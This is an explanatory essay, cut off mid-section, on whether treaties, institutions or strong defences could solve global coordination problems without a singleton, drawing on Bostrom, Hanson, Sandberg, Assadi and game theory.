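# Can Independent Powers Solve Global Coordination Problems Without a Singleton?

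## What a singleton is, and what the claim says

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it to argue about the long-run future. Humanity now divides supreme authority among nearly two hundred states, and nobody above them can compel them. Such independent powers often face coordination problems, in which agents who choose separately reach a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. In an arms race, for example, two rivals both pay for weapons and neither ends up safer. Bostrom suggested that some such problems may have no solution on a world scale while many independent powers exist, and that a singleton could solve them. Critics answer that treaties, common institutions or strong defences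 can do enough.

### The definition and the four problems

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether an agency qualifies depends on what is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it, while two singletons could exist in the same universe if neither could ever affect the other.

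Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some of his other examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as one agency. He says the same of a moral code that enforces itself, for example by telling its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow such a code and can check on one another easily enough, outsiders do better by joining, and the code can spread until it covers everyone. To count as a singleton, the code must also prescribe enough for world society to pursue goals in a coordinated way. A singleton could still contain a great variety of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

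Bostrom lists four coordination problems that he thinks may matter most for humanity's future:

- Arms races with weapons that could cause enormous destruction or even extinction. They are costly, he notes, even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space that burns up the resources of the cosmos. Here he relies on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts this outcome if no singleton exists.
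- Extreme inequality, as when one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then form a singleton itself. His point is that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.
- Evolution in a direction that nobody would choose, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits and practices succeed.

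He words the claim cautiously, writing that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with "a large number of independent agencies at the top level". The claim might therefore not cover a world of two or three great powers. He also separates it from what he calls the singleton hypothesis, the forecast that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thinks is more likely true than not. One can accept the forecast and reject the claim, since conquest could produce a singleton even if none was needed. He grants that a singleton could turn out bad, with a whole civilisation at stake.

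LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry last updated in 2020, restates the claim less cautiously. It says a suitable singleton would solve coordination problems "that would not otherwise be solvable".

### The trouble with "only"

Bostrom writes that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. Read strictly, this means only that any singleton can solve these problems. The disputed claim is the converse, that anything able to solve them is a singleton. Bostrom's list of examples is so broad that it nearly implies the converse too.

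The world's states could, without a world army or capital, build a dense web of agreements on weapons, space and dangerous technology, backed by inspections and penalties. If each state preferred to stay in, given what the others would do if it left or cheated, and the web worked so well that no state could break out, this order would already be a singleton by the reasoning Bostrom applies to the moral code. The EA Forum's wiki entry on the term sets an even looser requirement, that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent", which a permanent alliance would also meet. Any sufficiently general and lasting success by independent powers then counts as a success for the singleton. The claim that "only a singleton can solve global coordination problems" becomes very nearly true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

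It is only very nearly true because a treaty that solves a single problem does not give anyone control over the major features of the world. The definition also causes trouble when a central authority fails. A world government with courts and an army that could not stop its provinces from arming against each other would lack the essential property, so it would not be a singleton, and the failures of central authority would also be excluded from the evidence.

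For the dispute to have any content, three arrangements need separate names:

- A treaty on one issue. States bind themselves on one pollutant, say, or one class of weapon, and stay independent in everything else.
- A general self-enforcing order. Agreements, norms or an alliance reliably make the world act as one agency, and the members comply because each prefers to, given how the others would respond. This is a singleton in the broad sense.
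- A central authority with final coercive power over everyone in its domain. This is a singleton in the narrow sense.

The substantive claim is that for some global problems no arrangement that leaves the powers independent will be enough, whether single treaties or a general order, but a central authority with final coercive power would be. Bostrom's note does not commit him to this, since he allows that a moral code might do the job. But it is the version that can turn out false, either because independent powers might manage after all or because the central authority might fail where they failed. The claim is only about some problems, so solving one does not refute it, and many unsolved problems are solvable, so one failure does not establish it. To judge the claim, we need to know why a given attempt worked or failed, and whether the same cause is present in the problems on Bostrom's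 list.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to sort such problems. In the tables that follow, two powers each choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous of these games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the usual account credits Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation and in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. With arms in place of confessions, it looks like this:

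| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. A does better by arming in both cases. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A promise does not help, because it does not change these payoffs. Barrett (1999), writing on international cooperation, concludes that in a single round of this game "decentralization is fatal to the collective good".

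That falls short of proving Bostrom's claim. The economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, object that nobody can solve a true prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is never a stable outcome of that game. Anyone who seems to solve it has replaced it with a different game. A world sovereign could do so by fining any power that arms. A fine of 3 cuts the payoffs for arming from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2, which makes holding back better whatever the other side does. Other states could have the same effect by imposing an equal trade loss, as could repeated dealings in which a power that arms today loses cooperation later. The claim about central authority is then that, for some problems, nobody else can change the payoffs enough.

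The stag hunt has a different difficulty. In the fable, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here neither hunter gains by cheating. If A is sure that B will hunt the stag, A gets 4 by joining in and only 3 by leaving to hunt hare. But A may doubt that B will turn up. If *p* is the probability that B does, hunting stag is worth 4*p* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, hunting stag is worth only 2, so A does better hunting hare. Two hunters who both want the stag can therefore both end up with hares. States in this position would disarm if each could be confident that the other was disarming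 too. Inspection might give them that assurance, and they would then have no need for punishment.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest swapped, so a collision is worse than swerving alone.

| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
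| **A stands firm** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The online text *Social Dilemmas* finds the same ranking among parents providing refreshments for a school party. Each parent would most like someone else to do the work, then to share it, then to do it all, and would least like to have no party. With the numbers in the table, A does better by standing firm whenever it thinks B is more than one-third likely to give way. If both sides are that optimistic, they crash. The two outcomes in which exactly one side gives way are stable once the players reach them, so again nobody has to enforce them. But the players must settle who yields, and each has a reason to commit first to standing firm and leave the other to decide whether to yield.

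It therefore matters a great deal which game a global problem resembles. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. In chicken, a side gains by standing firm only if the other gives way. In the stag hunt, neither side gains by deserting a partner who cooperates.

### Three kinds of public good

Most world problems involve many countries, and economists usually analyse them as problems of supplying a public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. A global public good benefits whole countries in the same way. Suppose ten countries have 10 units each, and whatever they put into a common fund triples in value before all ten divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But each unit a country contributes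 returns only 0.3 units to that country, and a country that keeps its 10 while the other nine contribute ends with 37. Economists call this behaviour free riding, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

The example assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed how much depends on that assumption. Sometimes the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets, and sometimes only the largest one counts. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a *Resources* commentary written just after the Bali climate talks, gives a global example of each.

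Climate protection depends on countries' total effort because warming depends on total emissions. When the commentary appeared, even the United States and China each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but receives only a small share of the benefit, so each has a reason to let the others act.

The eradication of smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because one country that failed to stop the disease could have kept it alive for everyone. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The situation was close to a stag hunt, since every country had a reason to do its part so long as the others did theirs. Even rich countries stood to gain, because they could then stop using a vaccine that was costly and carried risks. But willingness was not quite enough, because each government also had to be able to do the work.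 Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the commentary's author doubts that eradication would succeed in such conditions.

The example for the single best effort is a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth. One successful deflection would save everyone, and the commentary's author is confident that it would happen because one country would find it worth paying for the whole project.

Hirshleifer is less optimistic about best-shot goods. He finds that, compared with simple addition, undersupply tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. The size of the stakes can reconcile the two views. When the good is worth more to a single country than it costs, someone will probably act, even if several capable countries first wait to see who pays, as in the game of chicken. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, expects some undersupply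 for that reason. When the benefits exceed the cost only for all countries combined, nobody may act. Preventing extinction by asteroid is an unusually favourable case because the benefit to one country alone could exceed the cost.

None of the three categories quite describes Bostrom's list. A table of Barrett's scheme by the research group AI Impacts (2016) includes a further category, "mutual restraint", for goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as nuclear non-proliferation. Arms races and a race for space belong there. Mutual restraint can resemble smallpox eradication in that one holdout may spoil the result for everyone, but here the holdout gains by it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such a player a foul dealer. If all but one disarm, the one that kept its weapons can subjugate the rest, who are then worse off than when everybody was armed. A small defector hardly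 matters in a climate treaty. Monaco and Montenegro, as Anomaly observes, emit too little to make a significant difference. But a small defector may still be dangerous if it has weapons that could destroy a civilisation. So the success against smallpox and the poor record on emissions are both weak evidence about whether independent powers can disarm.

### Hobbes on persons and sovereigns

The idea that peace requires one supreme power is centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces it to Dante, who argued in the early fourteenth century that when two equal rulers quarrel, a third with wider jurisdiction must judge between them. Hobbes, who made the best-known argument for a sovereign, did not extend it to a world government.

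In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts his argument from people's rough equality: even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Since neither can trust the other, it is reasonable to strike first, even for someone who would happily have lived within modest bounds. Competition, distrust and the desire for reputation all lead people to fight. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days without fighting, because people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has any assurance that they won't. Under such conditions no one farms, builds or trades, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes's remedy is a common power that keeps everyone in awe.

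Hobbes saw that kings, like individuals without a ruler, have no common power over them. They live in "the state and posture of gladiators", he writes, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he does not demand a sovereign over sovereigns. Kings protect their subjects' industry by standing guard in this way, so the lack of a common power over them does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler. He also thought leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The encyclopedia's entry treats his position as the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary.

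Later writers disputed the exemption. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that Europe's princes form an irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to judge their quarrels and a joint war against any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but the princes unlikely ever to adopt it. He also took a darker view than Hobbes of the existing world of states, writing that by forming states people had prevented private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". Hobbes's argument depends on farms and workshops carrying on behind the frontier while the kings watch each other, so it would not cover a war fought with the weapons at the top of Bostrom's list.

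## The argument from long-run competition

Even without a war, independent powers could end up with a future none of them wanted. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how ordinary growth might lead to this. If some ways of life gain resources faster than others, they will make up a growing share of the world, whatever anyone thinks of them. This tendency is selection pressure, and Bostrom fears that it could eventually remove most of what makes life worth living. He argues, with less hedging than in his note on the singleton, that if evolution leads by default to a terrible outcome, only a singleton could control it.

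### How growth could squeeze out what people value

Bostrom gives two scenarios. In one, people can become "uploads" by having a machine scan their brains in fine detail and run them as software, which can copy itself in moments. Uploads who want to get ahead start to hire specialist software for parts of their own thinking, such as arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to keep doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result could be a rich and very complicated society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Bostrom does not mind machines replacing biological humans, so long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have given up music, jokes, love and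 sport because non-stop drudgery is more competitive.

The argument from here to a singleton has five steps:

1. Some of the things people value may cost fitness, meaning that agents who have them gain resources and multiply more slowly than agents who don't.
2. Nobody can reliably stop the faster-growing kind of agent from appearing.
3. A society can protect the valued kind by taxing or restricting the other, but it pays for this with slower growth.
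4. If that society has independent rivals, the rivals that do not pay will outgrow it. In Bostrom's words, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level".
5. Only an order with no outside competitors can therefore keep the protection going, and such an order is a singleton.

Bostrom claims only that the traits we value may reduce fitness. In support, he points out that what people want already differs from what would maximise their number of descendants. A man who wanted as many children as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and hardly any men do. Human biology slows any correction of this mismatch, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes well over a decade to mature. Uploads would not face this delay, and their population might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so without limits on copying, average income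 would fall to near subsistence, leaving people little to spend on hobbies.

Bostrom himself considers a counterargument. Animals and people often do apparently useless things because these are hard to fake and so show something about whoever does them, as a peacock's tail shows its owner's health. Humour and art may survive for the same reason. He has three doubts. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Auditors might be able to verify a person's qualities directly, using fewer resources. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth. These doubts are reasons not to rely on display, but they do not show that it will disappear.

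Bostrom's case for the second step is stronger. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but agents also change as they learn, grow and acquire new abilities, and nobody can predict all the effects. In any case, some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to have more copies of themselves. A society that wants to keep the valued kind of life must therefore make that life profitable, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that stay whole. Bostrom does not think a free market would do this on its own. The faster-growing agents might steal from the others or lobby for laws in their own favour, and values might drift over the generations. The survival of the valued kind is also a public good, so agents may free ride on others' efforts to preserve it.

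Whether the argument extends from one society to many depends on how much protection slows growth and how long growth continues. Suppose two powers start out equal. One grows at 2 percent a year, while the other diverts some resources to protecting what it values and grows at 1.9 percent. After a thousand years the first is about 2.7 times as large as the second, and after roughly 2,350 years it is ten times as large. But after the first thousand years even the slower power is about 150 million times its original size, and both might have reached physical limits long before then. If growth stops there and neither can take anything from the other, their shares stop changing. A small handicap is ruinous only if growth continues through a great many doublings, or if the larger power can use its size to seize what the smaller one has.

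Bostrom thinks the smaller power probably could not hold out forever. Even if it could, he would count the result as a disaster, since its rival would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. He adds that the damage might come early, because a power that expects its rivals to outgrow it may drop its protections in advance.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Even if no power can levy the tax alone without falling behind, a group of powers might be able to levy it together, since then none would fall behind. Each would gain by secretly exempting itself, as in something like the prisoner's dilemma, so their agreement would need inspection and penalties. This is a reason to think the agreement would be difficult, but Bostrom gives no separate argument that it is impossible. He hardly needs one, because such an agreement, if it lasted, would itself be a singleton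 in the broad sense, but his argument does not establish the need for a singleton in the narrow sense.

Bostrom also describes how a war among independent agents might leave some agents of the valued kind permanently safe. If a general war for resources broke out, the two kinds of agent would probably not line up on opposite sides, but would form shifting alliances that included both. Advanced agents might also be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Coalitions would then bid for uncommitted agents, and some agents of the valued kind could strike a good bargain with the eventual winner. Those agents would stay safe because nobody in the winning coalition could change sides afterwards. Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour, and the scenario depends on nobody using a weapon that kills everyone.

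His conclusions are more modest than the phrase "only a singleton" suggests. He says we do not know whether evolution is heading anywhere terrible by default. Even if it is, he treats what to do now as a separate question, because creating a singleton could make a permanent worldwide tyranny more likely.

### Farmers, foragers and the present lull

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. It also gives the best historical example of such a change, the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet the early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased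 than the foragers. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

The example shows that competition can spread a way of life across almost the whole world even when it makes people worse off. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, by treaty or by government, so the spread of farming doesn't show which of the two would have prevented this. Nor does it show that unchosen changes are bad in the end. Most people now alive are richer, healthier and longer-lived than nearly all of their ancestors, including foragers, partly because of a history that nobody planned. Assadi's definition accordingly leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad.

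The argument reached a wide audience through "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Assadi lists it among the relatively few works to consider such futures at length. Alexander takes Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses the name for any competition in which people must give up something they value because their competitors have already given it up. He asks why this has not yet reduced everyone to bare survival, and finds four restraints. People have had resources to spare. Some sacrifices are physically impossible, since even the cruellest slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Firms and politicians often have to please people in order to win. And people sometimes coordinate. Alexander trusts only coordination to last, because new technology could remove the other three. He hopes for a superintelligent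 machine with human values, which would be a singleton.

The four restraints are a useful list of what would have to fail, but they do not justify his remedy without further argument. If coordination has held competition back so far, it has done so without a singleton.

Assadi gives two reasons to think the present lull will not last. The first, which is close to Alexander's point about spare resources, is that a fixed stock of resources can produce only so much wealth. Incomes are now far above subsistence, but once growth ends, a rising population could bring them back down. The second is that selection may not have had time to weed out practices that seem to hurt countries competitively, because technology keeps changing what is advantageous. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology one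 day stops improving, such practices will be under steady pressure for as long as the competition lasts.

### A race to settle space

Space would give this pressure far more room and time than the Earth does. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) built a model to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Bostrom later drew on that model when he warned about a race to colonise the cosmos.

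In the model, space is a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, because the craft at the front travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and no authority could catch them. The oasis therefore goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that settlers want different things, that colonies are free to act on those differences, and that the process continues for a long time.

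If a colony launches *N* seeds, and on average *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the trip, the colony founds *N*/*A* new ones. For example, a colony that launches 1,000 seeds at a moderate speed, of which one in a hundred survives, founds ten daughter colonies. A rival that launches 1,000 faster seeds, of which one in a thousand survives, founds only one, but that daughter is further out and has first pick of the empty oases ahead. As long as some family of colonies at the front has more than one surviving daughter per colony, part of the family can give up numbers for speed, by leaving a little sooner or flying a little further, and pull ahead of the rest. This stops only when each settled oasis produces, on average, one seed that survives to settle another, so *N* equals *A* at a stable frontier.

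Colonies at such a frontier devote nearly all their resources to speed. Hanson calculates that if the danger is the same at every point of the journey, a colony does equally well launching a trillion ordinary seeds or a million seeds that are twice as good at surviving it. The colony would therefore accept using a million times the resources on each tougher seed. Colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and rush to catch up. Bostrom worries about the waste in this process, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

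The model gives some support to the claim that the fastest settlers will take the frontier if nobody coordinates. It cannot show that only a singleton could coordinate the settlers, because it assumes that they do not coordinate. Hanson says that other assumptions would also be reasonable. The topics he leaves for later work include coordination between colonies and slower waves of settlers with different preferences. He also ignores differences in how hard oases are to defend.

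In the later and less technical *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson considers when coordination would stop being possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, anyone who breaks away can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers to catch up later. Once growth at the centre slows and everyone has much the same technology, a fast settler who has left can no longer be caught. If enough settlers with different aims get away after that point, no threat or reward from home can control the frontier. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

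So a world government faces a deadline as much as a treaty does. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could address this by building into every colonising craft a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass the desire on. But if engineers can do that, a group of independent powers could agree to launch only craft with such a desire. The singleton's real advantage is that it can put off wide settlement until the technology is ready, as Bostrom recommends. Independent powers would all have to hold back at once and trust one another not to launch early.

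### Racing first and living well afterwards

Another reply to Hanson's model is that settlers with good values might not have to lose, because they could race as hard as anyone and turn to what they care about only when the race is over. Assadi traces this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012.

Two neighbouring civilisations might start expanding at the same time, one wanting only to spread and the other wanting to fill the universe with happy lives. The second could send out the same fast, self-copying craft as the first, with an added instruction to start building those lives once there is nothing left to claim. The craft must already carry an engine, fuel, factories and a large store of technical knowledge, so the instruction adds almost nothing to its mass. If it slowed the craft by one part in a trillion, the second civilisation would fall a hundredth of a light-year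 behind over ten billion light-years. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in collisions with dust would matter more.

Even so small a handicap would be fatal in an endless competition, but selection among the settlers has a limited time to work. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and a craft setting out now could get to only a finite region around us. As that region fills up, settlers also have less reason to burn fuel in the way Hanson describes, because there are fewer unclaimed places to reach. Garbling of the instruction is less of a danger too, since computers can compare several copies and correct errors far better than living cells can.

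Hanson accepted that patient racers could keep much of what they reach if they controlled much of the frontier at the start, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a machine is a different task from finding a patient human. His answer addresses how the craft would behave, but it does not explain why the people who build them would pay for such a distant reward or agree on what the craft should be instructed to do.

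Another objection is that the patient settlers must be able to defend what they have taken. If they can't, they will have to keep putting everything into weapons, and the time for living well will never come. Hanson's later account is more encouraging on this point than the image of the wildfire. He assumes that travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up more than it brought in. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony with little effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources. Colonies could then leave a few settlers behind when the main party moves on. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving them, because it takes a small share of the colony's resources. The settlers who stayed could soon fill the region behind the frontier with developed colonies. What they would do with it is hard to predict,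 since it would depend on habits that had hardly been tested in the race.

Shulman's argument applies better to space settlement than to Bostrom's uploads. A settler can store good values as an instruction and act on them later. But an upload who rents out his judgement and gives up his leisure has already lost what Shulman's argument was meant to show could be saved, unless he can get it back. If economic competition has no clear end, there may never be a good time to do that.

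Later work suggests that the race might waste less than Hanson feared. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) studies civilisations that can turn matter into energy and send craft over very long distances. He finds that the resources burned for speed would be very small compared with the space the craft could reach. He builds on earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, in which a civilisation sends craft directly to all the reachable galaxies. Such long trips require few generations of colonies, so selection has fewer chances to favour recklessness. In his later account, however, Hanson explicitly assumes that no craft can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. How much competition would waste therefore depends a good deal on how far craft can reliably travel in one trip, which nobody knows yet.

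Sandberg also finds that if two groups set off from the same place at the same time with the same technology, the richer one can aim at every target the poorer one chooses and get there first. The poorer group's best hope is to concentrate on a few targets in secret, because if the richer one finds out, it can do the same and still win. A poorer group with a good plan can also beat a richer one that plans badly. In one of his examples, the leading group crosses 200 light-years in 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years by flying straight there, but only 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby systems. All this assumes that nobody can take what another group has claimed, which Sandberg justifies by arguing that a defender could destroy the resources before an invader got them.

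If the richer group usually wins, the decisive contest could take place before anyone leaves the solar system. Machines could mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material and use the energy to mine more. If the collectors double in number every year, a power that begins five years late faces a rival 32 times its size. Such a race could leave one power dominant whether or not global coordination required a singleton.

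Sandberg writes that settlers must have good ground rules before they lose contact, because enforcement fails over such distances. Conflict would encourage them to use resources too early, which could waste most of what those resources might yield in the far future. He does not say that only a single authority could set these rules.

### Three ways out

Assadi brings these possibilities together by asking what could prevent an evolutionary future, and finds three things that might.

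A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. Assadi defines a world government as a state with a monopoly of legitimate force over the whole of civilisation, which is close to a singleton in the narrow sense. Such a government would make it possible to choose the future but would not guarantee it, since it might choose not to act or might not last. Even a government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

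Strong multilateral coordination would let separate states restrain one another. It might become easier if people's values converge, or if technology helps them share information and make binding commitments. Assadi does not rely on this, since technology might help deception just as much. The line between such coordination and a world government is also blurred. For example, Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

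A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary. If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a community can live as it likes and ignore the competition. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands, where foragers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Their safety ended when ships improved, so the advantage has to last. Space might provide a more durable one, partly through distance and partly because the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. Assadi also includes Shulman's patient settlers in this category, since their plan works only if they can keep what they reach.

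Defensive advantage matters most in judging whether the word "only" is justified. A world of secure, separate communities does not act as one agency in any sense, so it is not a singleton even on Bostrom's broadest definition, yet each community could keep what it values. Bostrom could still object that the fast-growing communities would take everything that nobody owns yet. That would be a serious loss, but a smaller one than the disappearance of everything worth having.

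Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula for the least probability that one should give to an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Assadi recommends no particular values. With invented ones of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the product is 0.252, or about 25 percent. The same values divide up all the possibilities like this:

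| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 1 − 0.6 | 0.400 |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Neither, but a strong defensive advantage | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.108 |
| None of the three | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.252 |

On these figures, nearly half of the chance of escape, 0.348 out of 0.748, comes from outcomes without a world government. Someone who believes that escape requires a world government must set both middle rows to zero.

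Assadi uses the formula to argue that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident of at least one of the three conditions. This is a little less demanding than it sounds, because the formula multiplies the probabilities. Being about 78 percent confident of each condition, given that the earlier ones have failed, brings the product down to 1 percent. But those judgements are hard to make. In a world that has failed both to form a government and to coordinate, the later remedies may well be less likely to work too.

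The result is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Assadi states this assumption but does little to defend it, beyond saying that it is difficult to see how else one could prevent such a future. There are at least two reasons to doubt it. Competition might favour something that people would have chosen anyway, as it would if Bostrom's costly displays continued to give a competitive advantage. And the formula treats each condition as either present or absent, though partial remedies can add up. Suppose that a power gains 5 by dropping its protections. Moderately good defences reduce what it can take from others and cut the gain to 3, while moderately strict trade sanctions impose a loss of 4. The power would still gain 3 with the defences alone or 1 with the sanctions alone, but it would lose 1 with both, so it keeps its protections.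 Because neither remedy is strong by itself, this world would count as a failure under the formula.

One could reply that "strong" means strong enough, alone or in combination. That makes the assumption true by definition, but the probabilities must then change to include every combination of partial measures that would work.

It is safer to include this doubt in the calculation. Let *q* be the probability of an evolutionary future when all three conditions are missing, and *r* its probability when at least one of them holds. With the invented values, the total is 0.252*q* + 0.748*r*. Assadi's bound sets *q* at 1 and lets *r* be as low as zero. If *q* is only one half, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 13 percent. But *r* should be above zero, since a world government might collapse or never use its power. With *q* still at one half and *r* at 0.2, the total is about 28 percent, slightly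 above the original 25 percent. Assadi adds that the estimate must be scaled down for the chance that humanity dies out first or loses control to machines. A 20 percent chance that one of these happens would reduce the original 25 percent to about 20 percent.

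## The argument from technologies that many could misuse

A single invention might devastate civilisation within days, whereas selection pressure would probably take a very long time to ruin the future. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent things, and Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than careful policy.

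Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists had done the work. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Governments might ban physics research, but some scientists would guess the reason for the ban and tell their friends. No government could remove all the metal and glass. Some people would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. Even in the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

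### The semi-anarchic default condition

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot police well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that almost everyone condemns. Murder is illegal, for example, but it still happens.
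- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be more than twice that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of population.

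Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does not follow that only a singleton can save civilisation, because states that could reliably solve global coordination problems by treaty would already have left the default condition. Bostrom says that the necessary governance could come from one dominant power or from powerful multilateral institutions. Whether treaties could be reliable enough depends on the kind of danger.

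### Four kinds of dangerous invention

The battery bomb is a case of easy mass destruction, which Bostrom labels Type 1. How easy a technology must be to use to count as Type 1 depends on how much damage one use can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could instead release a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

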